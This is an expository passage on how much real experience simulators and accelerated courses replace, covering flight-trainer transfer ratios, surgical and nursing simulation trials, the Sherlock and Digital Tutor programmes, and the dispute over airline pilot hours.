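People may also lose a skill at work if a machine takes over part of the task. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the system with those done without AI in the three months after.

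Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients before the change (28.4%) and 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The rate may have fallen because they had begun to rely on the AI to direct their attention and searched less carefully without it.

The study cannot establish that the doctors lost skill, because the researchers did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period. The centres also performed many more colonoscopies in the later period, which may have left the doctors busier or changed the mix of patients. The detection rate with AI in the later period was 25.3%, lower than the rate without AI in the earlier period. AI assistance usually raises detection, so something besides lost skill may have changed.

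The result is still a good reason to test people without their usual assistance. If an AI overseer relies on software to flag suspicious actions, for example, some practice cases should leave the flags out. An instructor can then see whether the overseer still notices the faults.

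## Measuring how much real practice a simulator replaces

A flying school that buys a simulator usually hopes to cut the hours its students spend in the aircraft. To measure how many hours it can cut, researchers train one group with the simulator and another without it, then count how much real practice each group needs to reach the same standard. Rising scores in the simulator do not show this. Student pilots suit these experiments because they log every hour and finish with a flight test. Researchers in surgery and nursing ask a similar question but usually measure something other than hours.

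### The transfer effectiveness ratio

Researchers calculate the transfer effectiveness ratio (TER) as follows:

TER = (real hours needed without the simulator − real hours needed with it) ÷ simulator hours

In the summer of 1969, Kingsley Povenmire and Stanley Roscoe of the University of Illinois measured how many flight hours simulators saved students learning to fly a Piper Cherokee, a small single-engined aircraft. They published the results in *Human Factors* in 1971. Students who trained only in the aircraft needed about 45 flight hours to reach the standard for a private pilot's licence. Students who spent 11 hours in an old Link trainer, the AN-T-18, needed about 9 fewer flight hours, an average of about 0.8 flight hours saved per trainer hour. Eleven hours in a newer Link trainer, the GAT-1, saved 11 flight hours, or 1.0 per trainer hour.

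When the ratio is below 1, students spend longer in training overall, because each simulator hour saves less than an hour of flying. In a later comparison, 29 students took a course that was one-quarter simulation. They flew slightly fewer hours than 62 earlier students, but their training took significantly longer in total. A school may still accept this if simulator hours are cheaper, safer or easier to schedule than flights.

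Callender explains in *Transfer and Cost Effectiveness as Guides to Simulator/Flight Training Device Use* that negative transfer gives a ratio below zero because students then need extra flying.

Some researchers instead report percent transfer, the share of real practice that the simulator saves. In an example from *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning* (Payne, 1982), one group needs 10 hours in the aircraft and a group with simulator training needs 5, so percent transfer is 50%. If the second group spent 5 hours in the simulator, the ratio of aircraft hours saved to simulator hours is 1.0. If it spent 50 hours there, percent transfer would still be 50%, but the ratio would be only 0.1.

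A count of hours saved has the same weakness. AINonline's *Survey Highlights Benefits of Home Flight Simulation for Pilot, Controller Training* (2024) reports that student pilots who practised on home simulators saved an average of 5.5 flight hours, worth about $1,000. We can't turn that into a ratio without knowing how long they practised at home. The figure also comes from a Flight Simulation Association survey, not an experiment, so the students who practised at home may have been keener and would have learned faster in the air anyway.

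### Why the first hours save the most

Students tend to learn a simulator's easiest lessons first, so each extra simulator hour usually saves less flying time than the one before. The incremental ratio measures the saving from each added block of simulator time separately. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the ratio.

| Block of simulator time | Flight hours saved by the block | Incremental ratio |
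|---|---|---|
| First 5 hours | 5 | 1.0 |
| Next 5 hours | 2 | 0.4 |
| Last 5 hours | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Suppose a simulator hour costs $50 and a flight hour costs $200. A block then saves money only if its ratio is above 0.25, so the school should stop after the second block. The 5 hours in the third block would cost $250 and save $100 of flight time. A school that looked only at the average might miss this, because the ratio over all 15 hours is 0.5.

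Two years after their first experiment, Povenmire and Roscoe measured a curve of this kind in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer* (1972). They randomly assigned students with no flying experience to spend 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in the GAT-1 alongside their flying lessons, and 65 students completed the course.

| Hours in the trainer | Average flight hours to pass the test | Flight hours saved | Ratio for all trainer hours | Ratio for the added hours only |
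|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.4 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 40.3 | 5.2 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 38.6 | 6.8 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 37.9 | 7.5 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The first three hours in the trainer saved more than three hours of flying, while the last four saved about 40 minutes in total. Percent transfer still rose from 11% to 15% to 16%, so a school that used it as a guide would have kept adding trainer hours.

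An hour in the trainer cost $16, including the instructor, and an hour in the aircraft cost $22. Each trainer hour therefore had to save at least 0.73 of a flight hour to break even. Povenmire and Roscoe found that the flight time saved by each additional trainer hour fell below this between the fourth and fifth hours. Compared with training only in the aircraft, the 3-hour programme saved about $66 per student and the 7-hour programme saved about $38, while the 11-hour programme cost about $11 more than it saved.

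The exact stopping point is uncertain because only 9 to 14 students in each group passed, and the averages leave out those who failed. One of the 14 students in the 3-hour group failed, compared with seven of the 17 in the 11-hour group. That difference could be due to chance, but if the students who failed were slow learners, leaving them out made the 11-hour programme look better than it was.

The semester deadline also affected the results, because instructors had to get slower students through the test in time. This narrowed the differences between students. To get around this, the researchers scored each student's flying every ten hours and estimated when the student reached the required standard. The average savings were about the same by this measure, but individual times varied so much that the differences between groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.29). The experiment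 is better evidence that the savings tail off than that they do so after exactly four hours.

### Different ratios from the same trainer

In the first experiment, 11 hours in the GAT-1 saved 11 flight hours. In the second, the same 11 hours saved only about 7, although students who didn't use the trainer needed nearly the same number of flight hours in both experiments. The groups were so small that chance could explain the drop, but Povenmire and Roscoe suspected that the trainer had become less effective.

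In 1969 the trainer was new, and so were most of the instructors, who presented it to students with enthusiasm and put up with its breakdowns. By the second experiment, the trainer was no longer a novelty and the instructors had lost patience with it. The autumn weather in Illinois was also so good for flying that instructors saved the trainer for bad days later in the term. By then, students had often finished most of their lessons in the aircraft and were already familiar with many of the skills the trainer could have taught.

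A ratio therefore applies only to a simulator as used in a particular course. A school that buys the same simulator may get a different result if its instructors use it at the wrong time or treat it as a way to fill time in bad weather.

Published ratios may also be higher than an ordinary school should expect. Payne advises researchers to aim for an estimate near the maximum transfer the training could produce, for example by scheduling flights soon after the simulator sessions. This makes sense for testing whether a simulator can teach something at all, but a busy school with cancelled flights and long gaps between lessons will probably save less flight time.

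### Choosing which tasks to move to the simulator

A single ratio for a whole course can hide large differences between tasks. When researchers tested a desktop-computer trainer for the FAA, it cut flight time by more than 40% for some exercises and saved none on others. On some of those, students who had used it needed up to 25% more flight time. The trainer helped most when used to introduce a new task.

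Callender suggests calculating the ratio for each task and comparing it with the prices. If the aircraft costs $100 an hour and the simulator costs $50, students save money only on tasks with a ratio above 0.5. In their 2006 study of beginners, Macchiarella, Arban and Doherty found positive ratios for nearly all the tasks, but over half were below 0.5. At those prices, students would have paid more to learn many of the tasks in the simulator than in the air.

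The threshold falls as the aircraft becomes more expensive. An airline whose jet costs ten times as much per hour as its simulator needs a ratio of only 0.1. This helps explain why airlines use full flight simulators so heavily, while a small school may do better with a cheap desktop trainer.

One attempt at a task often takes less time in the simulator than in the aircraft, but Callender assumes the times are equal. After a practice landing, an instructor can put the simulator straight back on the approach, while a real aircraft has to fly round again. Researchers who count attempts instead of hours must adjust for this difference, or they will undervalue the simulator.

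The cost rule also leaves out danger, so schools should use it only for tasks that students can safely practise either way.

### What the reviews found

For *Flight Simulator Training Effectiveness* (1992), a meta-analysis for the US Navy, Hays, Jacobs, Prince and Salas found 247 documents on simulators in pilot training, but only 26 experiments gave enough information to analyse. These were military experiments from 1957 to 1986, 19 with jets and seven with helicopters, according to *Research Recommendations from the Airplane Simulation Transfer Literature* (Neal, Fussell and Hampton, 2020).

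Chief Learning Officer's *Simulation-Based Training* reports that in the jet experiments, more than 90% of the comparisons favoured training in both simulator and aircraft over training in the aircraft alone. This is strong evidence that adding a simulator usually improves training. But this percentage does not measure how much flying each simulator hour saved, so an airline could not use it to decide how many training flights to cut. The 26 experiments are also old, and most involve a kind of flying that few civilian pilots do.

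Later reviewers have struggled to add to these findings. Carretta and Dunlap reviewed 13 military papers from 1986 to 1997 and found that in some of them, performance improved for up to about 25 simulated missions and then levelled off. This fits the diminishing returns found in Illinois, though the tasks were very different. Carretta and Dunlap also complained that many researchers gave too little detail about their simulators and methods.

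In *Incremental transfer and cost effectiveness of groundbased flight trainers*, Rantanen and Talleur reviewed 19 studies spanning 56 years and found it difficult to draw clear conclusions about how best to use trainers. One reason may be the kind of variation that Povenmire and Roscoe found within a single university. If the instructors, the weather and the order of lessons all affect the ratio, 19 studies are too few to separate their effects from those of the trainer.

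### Tests in aircraft and tests in simulators

Many experiments that report transfer never test the trainees in an aircraft. In a true transfer test, one group trains with the simulator or feature under study, another trains without it, and both then fly the real aircraft. In a quasi-transfer test, a simulator replaces the aircraft. Neal and colleagues found 26 eligible studies of aeroplane training published since 2004: 16 quasi-transfer tests and 10 true ones. Only one of them measured incremental transfer.

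*Effectiveness of Computer-based Flight Simulation* describes an experiment of the indirect kind, with volunteers aged 16 to 71 who had never flown. One group of 29 learned a basic pattern of manoeuvres on Microsoft Flight Simulator, then flew it in the GAT-1 trainer until they reached the standard for a private pilot. Another group of 33 learned only in the GAT-1. Each hour on the computer saved 22.8 minutes in the GAT-1, a ratio of 0.38.

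That figure is in trainer hours. Multiplying it by the GAT-1's own ratio would probably give the wrong estimate of the flight time saved, because the computer may have taught the same lessons as the first few GAT-1 hours, which save the most flying.

Quasi-transfer tests let researchers give every pilot the same wind, record every movement of the controls and stage emergencies that would be too dangerous in the air. All the experiments on surprise stalls described earlier needed a simulator for this reason. But quasi-transfer tests can't detect an error that the training simulator and the test simulator share. If American Airlines had tested its upset course in its own simulator, pilots who had learned to apply full rudder and wait might have scored well. Negative transfer of that kind appears only when pilots fly the aircraft, or at least a simulator built on better data.

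True tests are more convincing about averages, but they can still mislead about individual pilots. Taylor, Talleur and colleagues (2004) checked the instrument flying of 75 pilots, each in a desktop trainer, a fixed training device or an aircraft, then checked them all again in the aircraft. According to Neal and colleagues' summary, the groups performed about equally well, but a pilot's result on the first check did not predict the result on the second. A school could conclude from the averages that the three were interchangeable for practice, but it could not rely on one check in any of them to decide who was ready to fly.

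### Surgical simulators and the first real operations

In surgery, researchers usually measure how well trainees perform in an early real operation, because surgeons, unlike pilots, do not log hours towards a flight test. *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance* (Seymour, Gallagher and colleagues, 2002) reported the first randomised, blinded trial of this kind. Sixteen trainee surgeons at Yale had the usual training, and half of them also practised on a virtual reality simulator.

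The simulator showed simple shapes rather than a patient or an organ. Trainees used two instruments to hold a sphere in place inside a cube on the screen and touched it with a virtual version of the electrical hook that surgeons use to cut and seal tissue. They trained in sessions of about an hour until they matched experienced surgeons' scores with both hands twice in a row, which took three to eight sessions.

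Every trainee then used keyhole surgery to separate a real patient's gallbladder from the liver. Two reviewers watched videos of the operations and noted whether any of eight kinds of error occurred in each minute. Neither the reviewers nor the supervising surgeons knew who had used the simulator.

| Result | With simulator training | Usual training only |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per operation | 1.19 | 7.38 |
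| Average times per operation that progress stalled | 0.25 | 2.19 |
| Gallbladder injuries, whole group | 1 | 5 |
| Burns to other tissue, whole group | 1 | 5 |
| Supervisor takeovers, whole group | 0 | 6 |

Trainees who had used the simulator also finished 29% faster, but that difference was not statistically significant. Slower operations gave the reviewers more time to find errors, but this effect is far too small to explain the sixfold difference in errors.

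For a trial of 16 people, this is impressive evidence that hand skills can carry over from a very plain simulator. It does not give a transfer effectiveness ratio, because the researchers did not measure how many more operations the other group would have needed to catch up. Seymour and colleagues note that surgeons also need other skills, such as recognising anatomy, making decisions and planning alternatives. The supervisors identified and divided the structures that connect the gallbladder before the scored part of the operation began, so the trainees did not have to decide which structures to divide.

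Some later trials tested surgeons on pig models instead of patients. *The impact of virtual reality simulation training on operative performance* (Humm, Mohan and colleagues, 2022) combined randomised trials of virtual reality training for gallbladder removal, including several of this kind. A pig is much closer to a patient than a screen is, but these trials share some of the weaknesses of testing pilots in a second simulator.

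### How seven hours came to equal 20 to 50 operations

A Danish trial came closer to measuring how much real experience a simulator can replace. *Effect of virtual reality training on laparoscopic surgery* (Larsen, Soerensen and colleagues, 2009) reported on 24 trainee gynaecologists from seven hospital departments. The researchers randomly assigned 13 to simulator training and 11 to the usual teaching, and could analyse results for 21 of them.

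Trainees in the simulator group practised removing a fallopian tube on screen until they reached an expert's score twice in a row. They needed about 28 simulated operations, which took an average of 7 hours and 15 minutes in total. Trainees in both groups then performed the operation on a patient for the first time, while a supervisor gave spoken advice. Two assessors scored the videos without knowing who had used the simulator. The typical operation took 12 minutes in the simulator group and 24 minutes in the other group.

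The researchers then compared the scores with those from an earlier study that had used the same scale to rate surgeons with different amounts of experience.

| Surgeons | Median score (scale of 10 to 50) |
|---|---|
| Earlier study: fewer than 5 operations | 24 |
| Earlier study: 20 to 50 operations | 33 |
| Earlier study: experts | 39 |
| Danish trial: usual training | 23 |
| Danish trial: simulator training | 33 |

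On this basis, Larsen and colleagues judged that the simulator group performed like someone who had done 20 to 50 operations. They estimate that a trainee can take a year or more to perform even 28 of these operations in a hospital. If they are right, a day's practice on the simulator could teach a trainee what might otherwise take at least that long to learn.

The trainees matched the more experienced surgeons' score on a single operation, which they had just practised about 28 times. Nobody tested them on a different operation, where a surgeon with 20 to 50 real cases might have done much better. The researchers had also introduced the simulator group to the rating scale, which may have taught the trainees what the assessors would reward.

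The patients were also unusually straightforward. For safety and comparability, the researchers left out anyone who was very thin or overweight, had a serious general illness or possible cancer, or had already had surgery in the lower abdomen. Scar tissue from an earlier operation can hide or move the structures a surgeon is looking for, so patients who have had surgery there are the ones who most often require judgment. The trial shows that seven hours of practice can replace a good deal of early technical experience, but it can't show how much of the rest the trainees still lacked.

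A Belgian trial by De Win and colleagues (2016) suggests that the benefit of a simulator depends on how trainees use it. The trial included thirty final-year medical students about to start surgical training. Some worked through a series of practice models, from suture pads and chicken skin to live rabbits, and had to reach a set standard at each stage. When the trainees later removed gallbladders from patients, this group had lower odds of causing bleeding or liver damage than trainees who had used simulators without having to meet a standard. This fits the evidence for mastery learning and is a reason to be wary of measuring simulator training in hours.

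### Replacing half of nursing students' clinical hours

Nursing schools face this question directly because regulators require students to spend a certain amount of time with patients. *The NCSBN National Simulation Study* (Hayden, Smiley and colleagues, 2014) tested what happens when simulation replaces part of that time. The body that represents American nursing regulators ran the study, and 666 students at ten nursing programmes completed it.

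The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. The first spent no more than 10% of its clinical hours in simulation and the rest with patients. Simulation replaced 25% of the clinical hours in the second group and 50% in the third. By the end of their courses, the groups did not differ significantly in nursing knowledge, in their instructors' ratings of their clinical competence, or in how many passed the national licensing examination.

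Simulation replaced time with patients hour for hour, so equal results might suggest a ratio of about 1. They might also mean that some of the clinical hours could have been cut without any replacement, since students on a ward may spend long periods watching, waiting or repeating tasks they already know. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed a group that gave up half its clinical hours and got no simulation, which few nursing schools would agree to.

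The study still gives schools good reason to replace up to half of clinical hours with well-run simulation. The instructors had training in running the scenarios and debriefs, so a school that buys manikins without training its staff can't assume it will get the same result. No group trained entirely in simulation. The students who replaced half their clinical hours spent the other half with patients, where they could discover what the scenarios had left out.

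### Hours to a known standard

All these measures depend on a standard set in advance. The Illinois students had to fly ten manoeuvres from the FAA's test guide, and observers scored how far they strayed from the correct height, heading or speed. A trainer that helped students pass sooner got a good ratio, whether or not it helped them decide what to do when the weather worsened.

The calculation also gives every saved flight hour equal weight. If a student passes after 38 flight hours instead of 45, the ratio is the same whether the seven missing hours would have been uneventful or included a first radio failure, and a test of planned manoeuvres won't show the difference.

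Researchers cannot calculate how much real practice a simulator replaces for emergencies as rare as malignant hyperthermia, because nobody knows how many hours of real practice it would take to learn to treat them. They can still compare how trained and untrained doctors perform on a simulated case.

Measuring judgment requires testing people on unfamiliar cases. In the experiment on varied practice, counting hours would have shown no difference between the two methods, because both groups practised for half an hour.

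Researchers could borrow the Danish method and compare trainees' scores on unfamiliar cases with those of people who have done the job for one, five or twenty years. This comparison would be easy to understand, but it assumes that people get better with experience. The simulated crises with board-certified anaesthetists gave little support for that assumption, so matching a twenty-year veteran might not require much skill. Scoring trainees against known correct answers is safer, with experienced colleagues' scores used only as a secondary reference.

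## Replacing years of experience: accelerated courses and airline licences

Flying schools hope simulators will save them some hours, but some trainers claim their courses can replace years of experience. Two American military projects gave technicians concentrated practice on difficult faults, then compared them with colleagues who had served for about a decade. Airline regulators face a similar question on a much larger scale, and they disagree about how much flying a pilot should do before joining an airline.

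### Sherlock and the faults trainees rarely saw

When US Air Force mechanics suspect that an electronic unit in an F-15 fighter is faulty, they send it to a repair shop. A technician there connects it to a test station, a large machine that feeds the unit the signals it would receive in flight and measures the response. If a test fails, the fault may be in the unit, the cables or the station. Station faults are especially hard to find because a technician can see very little of what the machine is doing.

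Trainees got little practice at this. Stations rarely broke down, and the hardest problems often went to the most experienced technicians, because the shop's first duty was to keep aircraft flying. In the 1980s the Air Force and the University of Pittsburgh built a computer program called Sherlock to give trainees that practice.

According to Parker's *Success in Tutoring Electronic Troubleshooting*, the first version contained 34 practice faults. The researchers ordered them using what they had learned from studying how experts traced faults and where novices went wrong. Trainees decided where to measure, read the result and replaced suspect parts on screen. If they got stuck, they could ask for hints, ranging from a summary of the steps so far to detailed instructions for the next one.

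The researchers tested Sherlock on 32 technicians at two air bases. They paired technicians of similar skill and randomly chose one from each pair to spend about 20 hours on Sherlock over three weeks, while the other continued ordinary on-the-job training. In tests before and after this period, all the technicians talked an examiner through how they would find a fault.

The two groups started with similar scores (56 for the Sherlock group and 53 for the others), but the Sherlock group finished about 20 points ahead and was still about 15 points ahead five to six months later. Its members averaged 28 months' experience but scored about as well as skilled technicians who averaged 114 months.

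*Cognitive Technology Extends the Work Environment and Accelerates Learning in Complex Jobs* (Gott, 1995) reports a trial of a second version of the program, in which trainees could now compare their own steps with an expert's solution after each problem. Eighteen technicians used the program and 23 continued ordinary training. Thirteen master technicians, who averaged more than ten years in the job, took the tests for comparison. The researchers also tested people on a piece of equipment none of them knew, nicknamed Frankenstation.

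| Test | Ordinary training | Sherlock | Masters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar station, first spoken problem | 59 | 95 | 85 |
| Familiar station, second spoken problem | 58 | 91 | 86 |
| Familiar station, written test | 75 | 87 | 86 |
| Unfamiliar equipment, spoken problem | 55 | 82 | 91 |
| Unfamiliar equipment, written test | 72 | 80 | 88 |

On the station they had practised with, the Sherlock group did at least as well as the masters. On the unfamiliar equipment, they closed three-quarters of the gap between trainees and masters in the spoken test and half of it in the written one. The groups were too small to measure the remaining gap precisely, but ten years of varied work may well have taught the masters things about electronics that Sherlock did not.

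These trainees had learned a way of investigating as well as a set of answers. They swapped far fewer parts than the other trainees and took more voltage measurements, which are harder to make and interpret. Technicians tend to swap parts when they run out of ideas. The trainees were not significantly better at avoiding unsafe actions.

Both trials tested people in conversation or on paper, partly because using real equipment would have been expensive, so they do not show whether Sherlock's trainees repaired real stations faster or more reliably.

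### What the four years consisted of

Fletcher and Morrison (2014), in *Accelerating Development of Expertise*, cite assessments in which 20 to 25 hours on Sherlock improved performance on difficult, rare faults about as much as four years on the job. If stations seldom fail and senior colleagues handle the worst cases, a technician might spend only a few days of those four years diagnosing difficult station faults. Sherlock's trainees may have needed about as much practice, but they did not have to wait for the faults to occur.

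The figure covers only one part of the job. The trainees had also worked in the repair shops for more than two years on average, so they were adding simulated practice to real experience. A recruit with no experience might have gained much less from the same 20 hours.

### The Digital Tutor

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, set out to train people with no such experience. Its Digital Tutor was a 16-week course for new Navy recruits who would maintain ships' computer networks, meant to make them as skilled as technicians who had spent years at sea.

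The developers observed and interviewed technicians whose colleagues considered them experts, to find out which problems and experiences had taught them most. They also recruited 24 specialists who were good at teaching one person at a time, and built software that imitated their methods. The software rarely gave recruits the answer, and prompted them to explain their right answers as well as their wrong ones. If recruits misapplied an idea they had already mastered, it let them continue until they could see the mistake for themselves.

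Recruits spent about six hours a day with the Tutor, working on the same software that ships used. They then spent two hours in a study hall with a Navy instructor, who could also tell them about life at sea.

*A Digital Tutor for Accelerating Technical Expertise* (Fletcher and Casebeer, 2014) reports a 2012 comparison of 12 Tutor graduates with two other groups of 12. The researchers picked the Tutor graduates at random from two classes, but the selection of the other groups gave those groups an advantage. One consisted of the first 12 people in a class of 30 to pass a certification exam after a 35-week classroom course. The other consisted of technicians whom their commanders considered especially capable and who averaged more than nine years in the fleet.

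The main test lasted two and a half days. Teams of three worked on faults taken from a database of more than 20,000 requests for help that ships had sent to specialists ashore. The Tutor teams solved 104 of the 140 problems they attempted (74%), while the fleet teams solved 52 of 100. The Tutor teams also left fewer harmful changes in the system, which matters because technicians cause about a fifth of the problems that ships report.

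The table gives the differences in standard deviations. A positive number means that the Tutor graduates did better.

| Test | Compared with fleet technicians | Compared with classroom graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting | 4.19 | 7.98 |
| Written knowledge test | 3.11 | 3.54 |
| Interview with senior technicians | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| Designing and building a network | 0.74 (not significant) | 1.52 |
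| Computer security | −0.97 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |

The troubleshooting figures are very large, but they come from only four teams in each group. Team totals also tend to vary less than individual scores, which makes any difference look larger when measured in standard deviations. The percentages of problems solved are a better guide to the size of the advantage.

The security result was accidental. The Navy recalled the expert who was due to teach security, and his substitutes relied heavily on lectures. The Tutor graduates did no better than the classroom graduates in that subject. This suggests that individual tutoring and practice produced the gains in other subjects, since brighter or keener recruits would probably have done better at security too.

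### What the Digital Tutor left untested

The researchers tested the technicians on real faults that mattered to the Navy, not problems invented to suit the course. But ships asked for help only when their own technicians could not solve a problem, so the test concentrated on gaps in the fleet's knowledge and left out much of what experienced technicians dealt with successfully every day. It was a good test of whether the Tutor could fill those gaps, but a poor one of whether its graduates knew everything the others had learned in nine years at sea.

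The graduates also took the tests within about a month of finishing the course, before they had joined a ship, so the results can't show how much they would remember a year later. Nor can they show how the graduates would cope with a network failure at sea while handling their other duties.

The developers later extended the course to 18 weeks for veterans looking for civilian work. Of the 97 who completed it, 83 had been unemployed. Fletcher and Casebeer report that nearly all who then looked for work found it, at an average salary of $65,000. Employers evidently valued the training, but job offers are based on expected performance and don't measure how well the graduates later did the work.

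Sherlock and the Digital Tutor are both good evidence that people can learn to diagnose rare faults much faster than they would at work. In both cases, an expert could say afterwards what was wrong, and the trainee could find out quickly whether a repair would have worked. An organisation training AI overseers could collect practice cases as the Navy did, from decisions its reviewers had to refer to someone else, but only those for which somebody later established the right answer.

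### Two routes to an airline job

Airlines and regulators have argued for years about whether a similar shortcut is safe for pilots. In 2006 ICAO introduced the multi-crew pilot licence (MPL) for cadets, who usually start with little or no flying experience and train from early on to work as one of an airliner's two pilots. The course must include at least 240 hours of real and simulated flying, usually mostly in simulators. Graduates can then fly passengers as first officers, alongside a captain.

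The United States instead increased the experience it required. After the Colgan crash in 2009, Congress required first officers to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, as captains already did. Since 2013 this has normally taken 1,500 hours of flight time, whereas a new first officer could previously qualify with about 250. But graduates of approved aviation degree courses can start with 1,000 or 1,250 hours, and former military pilots with 750.

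The two systems differ in more than the amount of simulation. An MPL cadet follows a single course designed around airline work. An American trainee typically qualifies in small aircraft, then builds up the remaining hours by teaching beginners or doing other jobs such as towing advertising banners. If one group performed better, it would be hard to tell whether the simulators, the structure of the course or the choice of trainees had made the difference.

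### The pilots' union and the regional airlines

The Air Line Pilots Association, the main American pilots' union, defends the 1,500-hour rule. It argues that a first officer is a full member of the crew, not an apprentice, and has to land the aircraft alone if the captain collapses and speak up if the captain makes a bad decision. In the union's view, pilots learn to do this by flying real aircraft, where bad weather and mechanical trouble arrive without warning and poor decisions have consequences. It argues that a simulator presents only the problems its designers thought to include. The union adds that deaths on American airlines fell steeply after Congress passed the law, and that an airline short of pilots should offer better pay.

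The regional airlines fly smaller aircraft for the big carriers and hire many of the country's new pilots. They reply that flight hours don't measure what a pilot has learned. Someone who spends 1,000 hours circling a small airfield in good weather gets no practice at flying a jet, working with a captain or dealing with ice. They may also forget some of their training and pick up habits that an airline has to correct. A well-designed course could teach the missing skills directly, including how to handle emergencies that are too dangerous to practise in the air. The airlines also note that both Colgan pilots had more than 1,500 hours, so the rule would not have disqualified either of them.

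Unplanned events are valuable because nobody has simplified them for the trainee, but 1,500 hours of flying do not guarantee that a pilot will meet many. The airlines may underrate what pilots learn from teaching beginners. An instructor spends much of the day watching another pilot for mistakes and deciding when to step in, which is similar to what a first officer does when the captain is flying.

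Earlier research does not clearly support either side. One study of commuter and air-taxi pilots found that those with less than 5,000 hours were almost twice as likely to have an accident as those with more. In another study, which tested pilots' decisions in flight, total hours mattered less than hours in command and hours flown in the previous 90 days.

### Cadets and experienced pilots at three airlines

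*Pilot experience and performance in an airline environment* (Todd and Thomas, 2013), published by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), is a more direct comparison. It uses records from three airlines that hired both cadets and pilots who had already flown elsewhere. The airlines' check captains had marked the pilots from 1 to 5, both in a simulator and on ordinary flights. None of the pilots had trained for the MPL, so the study is about cadets in general rather than that licence.

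| Airline | When the simulator check took place | Average hours by then (cadets / experienced entrants) | Simulator measures on which experienced entrants did better | Measures on ordinary flights on which they did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Soon after joining | 1,042 / 4,729 | 7 of 17 | 1 of 14 |
| B | 5 years after joining | 3,984 / 11,158 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 21 |
| C | Within 5 years of joining | 1,185 / 6,923 | 1 of 15 | 2 of 16 |

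The table counts only differences that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. In each case, more of the experienced entrants exceeded the required standard. At Airline A, for example, 88% of them did so when handling an engine failure at cruising altitude, compared with 74% of the cadets. At Airline C, 74% of the experienced entrants exceeded the standard for leadership in the simulator, compared with 45% of the cadets.

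Every pilot eventually met the standard, although a few at Airline C needed a second check on ordinary flights. Todd and Thomas concluded that recruiting cadets was a valid option and found no evidence that cadets were less competent.

That conclusion relies heavily on the pass mark. A test that everyone passes can't show whether one group has a larger margin of safety than another. Cadets who failed their training or left early would not appear in the records. The simulator checks also included many standard manoeuvres, and the NASA experiment with Boeing 747 pilots showed that people can fly such manoeuvres perfectly but still struggle when an emergency takes an unfamiliar form.

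### Hours gained before and after joining

Airline B's results changed when Todd and Thomas divided the pilots by flight hours instead of by how they had joined. All 19 pilots with fewer than 1,500 hours were former cadets, as were 43 of the 150 with more.

| Simulator measure at Airline B | Under 1,500 hours: exceeded the standard | Over 1,500 hours: exceeded the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Handling the aircraft | 16% | 69% |
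| Command | 11% | 66% |
| Situation awareness | 26% | 68% |

About a fifth of the low-hour pilots also had to repeat the landing with a failed engine, compared with 3% of the others.

Hours therefore seemed to matter a good deal, but whether pilots had gained them before or after joining the airline seemed to matter much less. By their five-year check, the average cadet had flown nearly 4,000 hours, mostly in airliners with a captain in the next seat. These findings support both the union's belief that experience makes pilots better and the airlines' belief that pilots can gain it at work. They do not show that simulators can replace experience, since the cadets had plenty of both by then.

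The marks may exaggerate the gap, because check captains know roughly how experienced a pilot is and may give a newcomer a 3 for flying that would earn a veteran a 4. Todd and Thomas saw signs of this at Airline B, where low-hour pilots tended not to get marks above 3. An airline could avoid the problem by having outside assessors mark recordings without knowing who was flying.

### Recorded flights

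Data from aircraft recorders don't depend on the check captains' expectations. *A Quantitative Analysis of the Impact of Traditional vs. MPL* (Balkan, Soran and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of one airline fleet's flights between January 2024 and March 2025 to compare 123 first officers who had trained for the MPL with 251 who had taken the traditional route. It counts how often, per 1,000 flights, an aircraft went outside set limits, for example by touching down too hard or too far along the runway.

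The MPL group had significantly fewer hard landings (p = 0.008) and long touchdowns (p < 0.001). The researchers also report better results for the MPL group on stall warnings and fuel imbalance. They conclude that their findings do not support claims that the MPL harms manual flying skills.

This evidence is useful because critics often worry that pilots who train mainly in simulators will handle a real aircraft badly. The p-values suggest that the difference was not due to chance, but they don't show whether it was large enough to matter. The researchers compared 17 kinds of event and seven aspects of manual flying, so one or two differences could easily reach p < 0.05 by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the landing results, whose p-values are much lower.

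The pilots were not randomly assigned to a training route, so the result could have other explanations. The airline may have selected its MPL cadets more strictly or taught them its own landing technique from the start. One group may have had more experience on that aircraft, or flown more often to airports with long runways and calm weather. The captain beside each first officer may give advice or take over before the aircraft exceeds its limits. A few pilots who often land hard could also affect a group's rate considerably, since each makes many flights.

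Flight recordings also reveal little about judgment. They can show that a pilot landed smoothly, but not whether the crew should have diverted to another airport half an hour earlier.

### Why accident counts cannot settle the dispute

The union and the airlines both cite safety records, but fatal airline accidents are too rare for a reliable comparison of the two routes. Suppose inexperienced first officers raised the rate of fatal accidents by half, from 1 to 1.5 per 10 million flights. Over 20 million flights, we would expect three fatal accidents instead of two. Chance alone often produces a bigger difference than that, so even a serious increase in risk could go unnoticed for years.

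American airlines introduced new stall training and new limits on pilots' working hours along with the 1,500-hour rule, so it is hard to tell how much the required flight hours contributed to the fall in deaths. Comparing countries is no easier, because aircraft, weather, air traffic control and captains' experience differ between them.

Most accidents also have several causes, and a first officer's experience may not be one of them. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The collision isn't evidence against the 1,500-hour rule just because the rule was in force at the time, and the rule can't be credited with every safe year before the collision.

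Smaller errors are more common than crashes and so easier to study, as the recordings of hard landings show. But researchers still have to establish that a pilot who makes fewer small errors is also less likely to crash.

### The American rule in 2026

In 2022 Republic Airways, a regional airline, asked the FAA to let graduates of its training programme start work with 750 flight hours, as former military pilots can. Republic argued that its structured course would prepare them just as well. The FAA refused, deciding that the exemption would harm safety and was not in the public interest.

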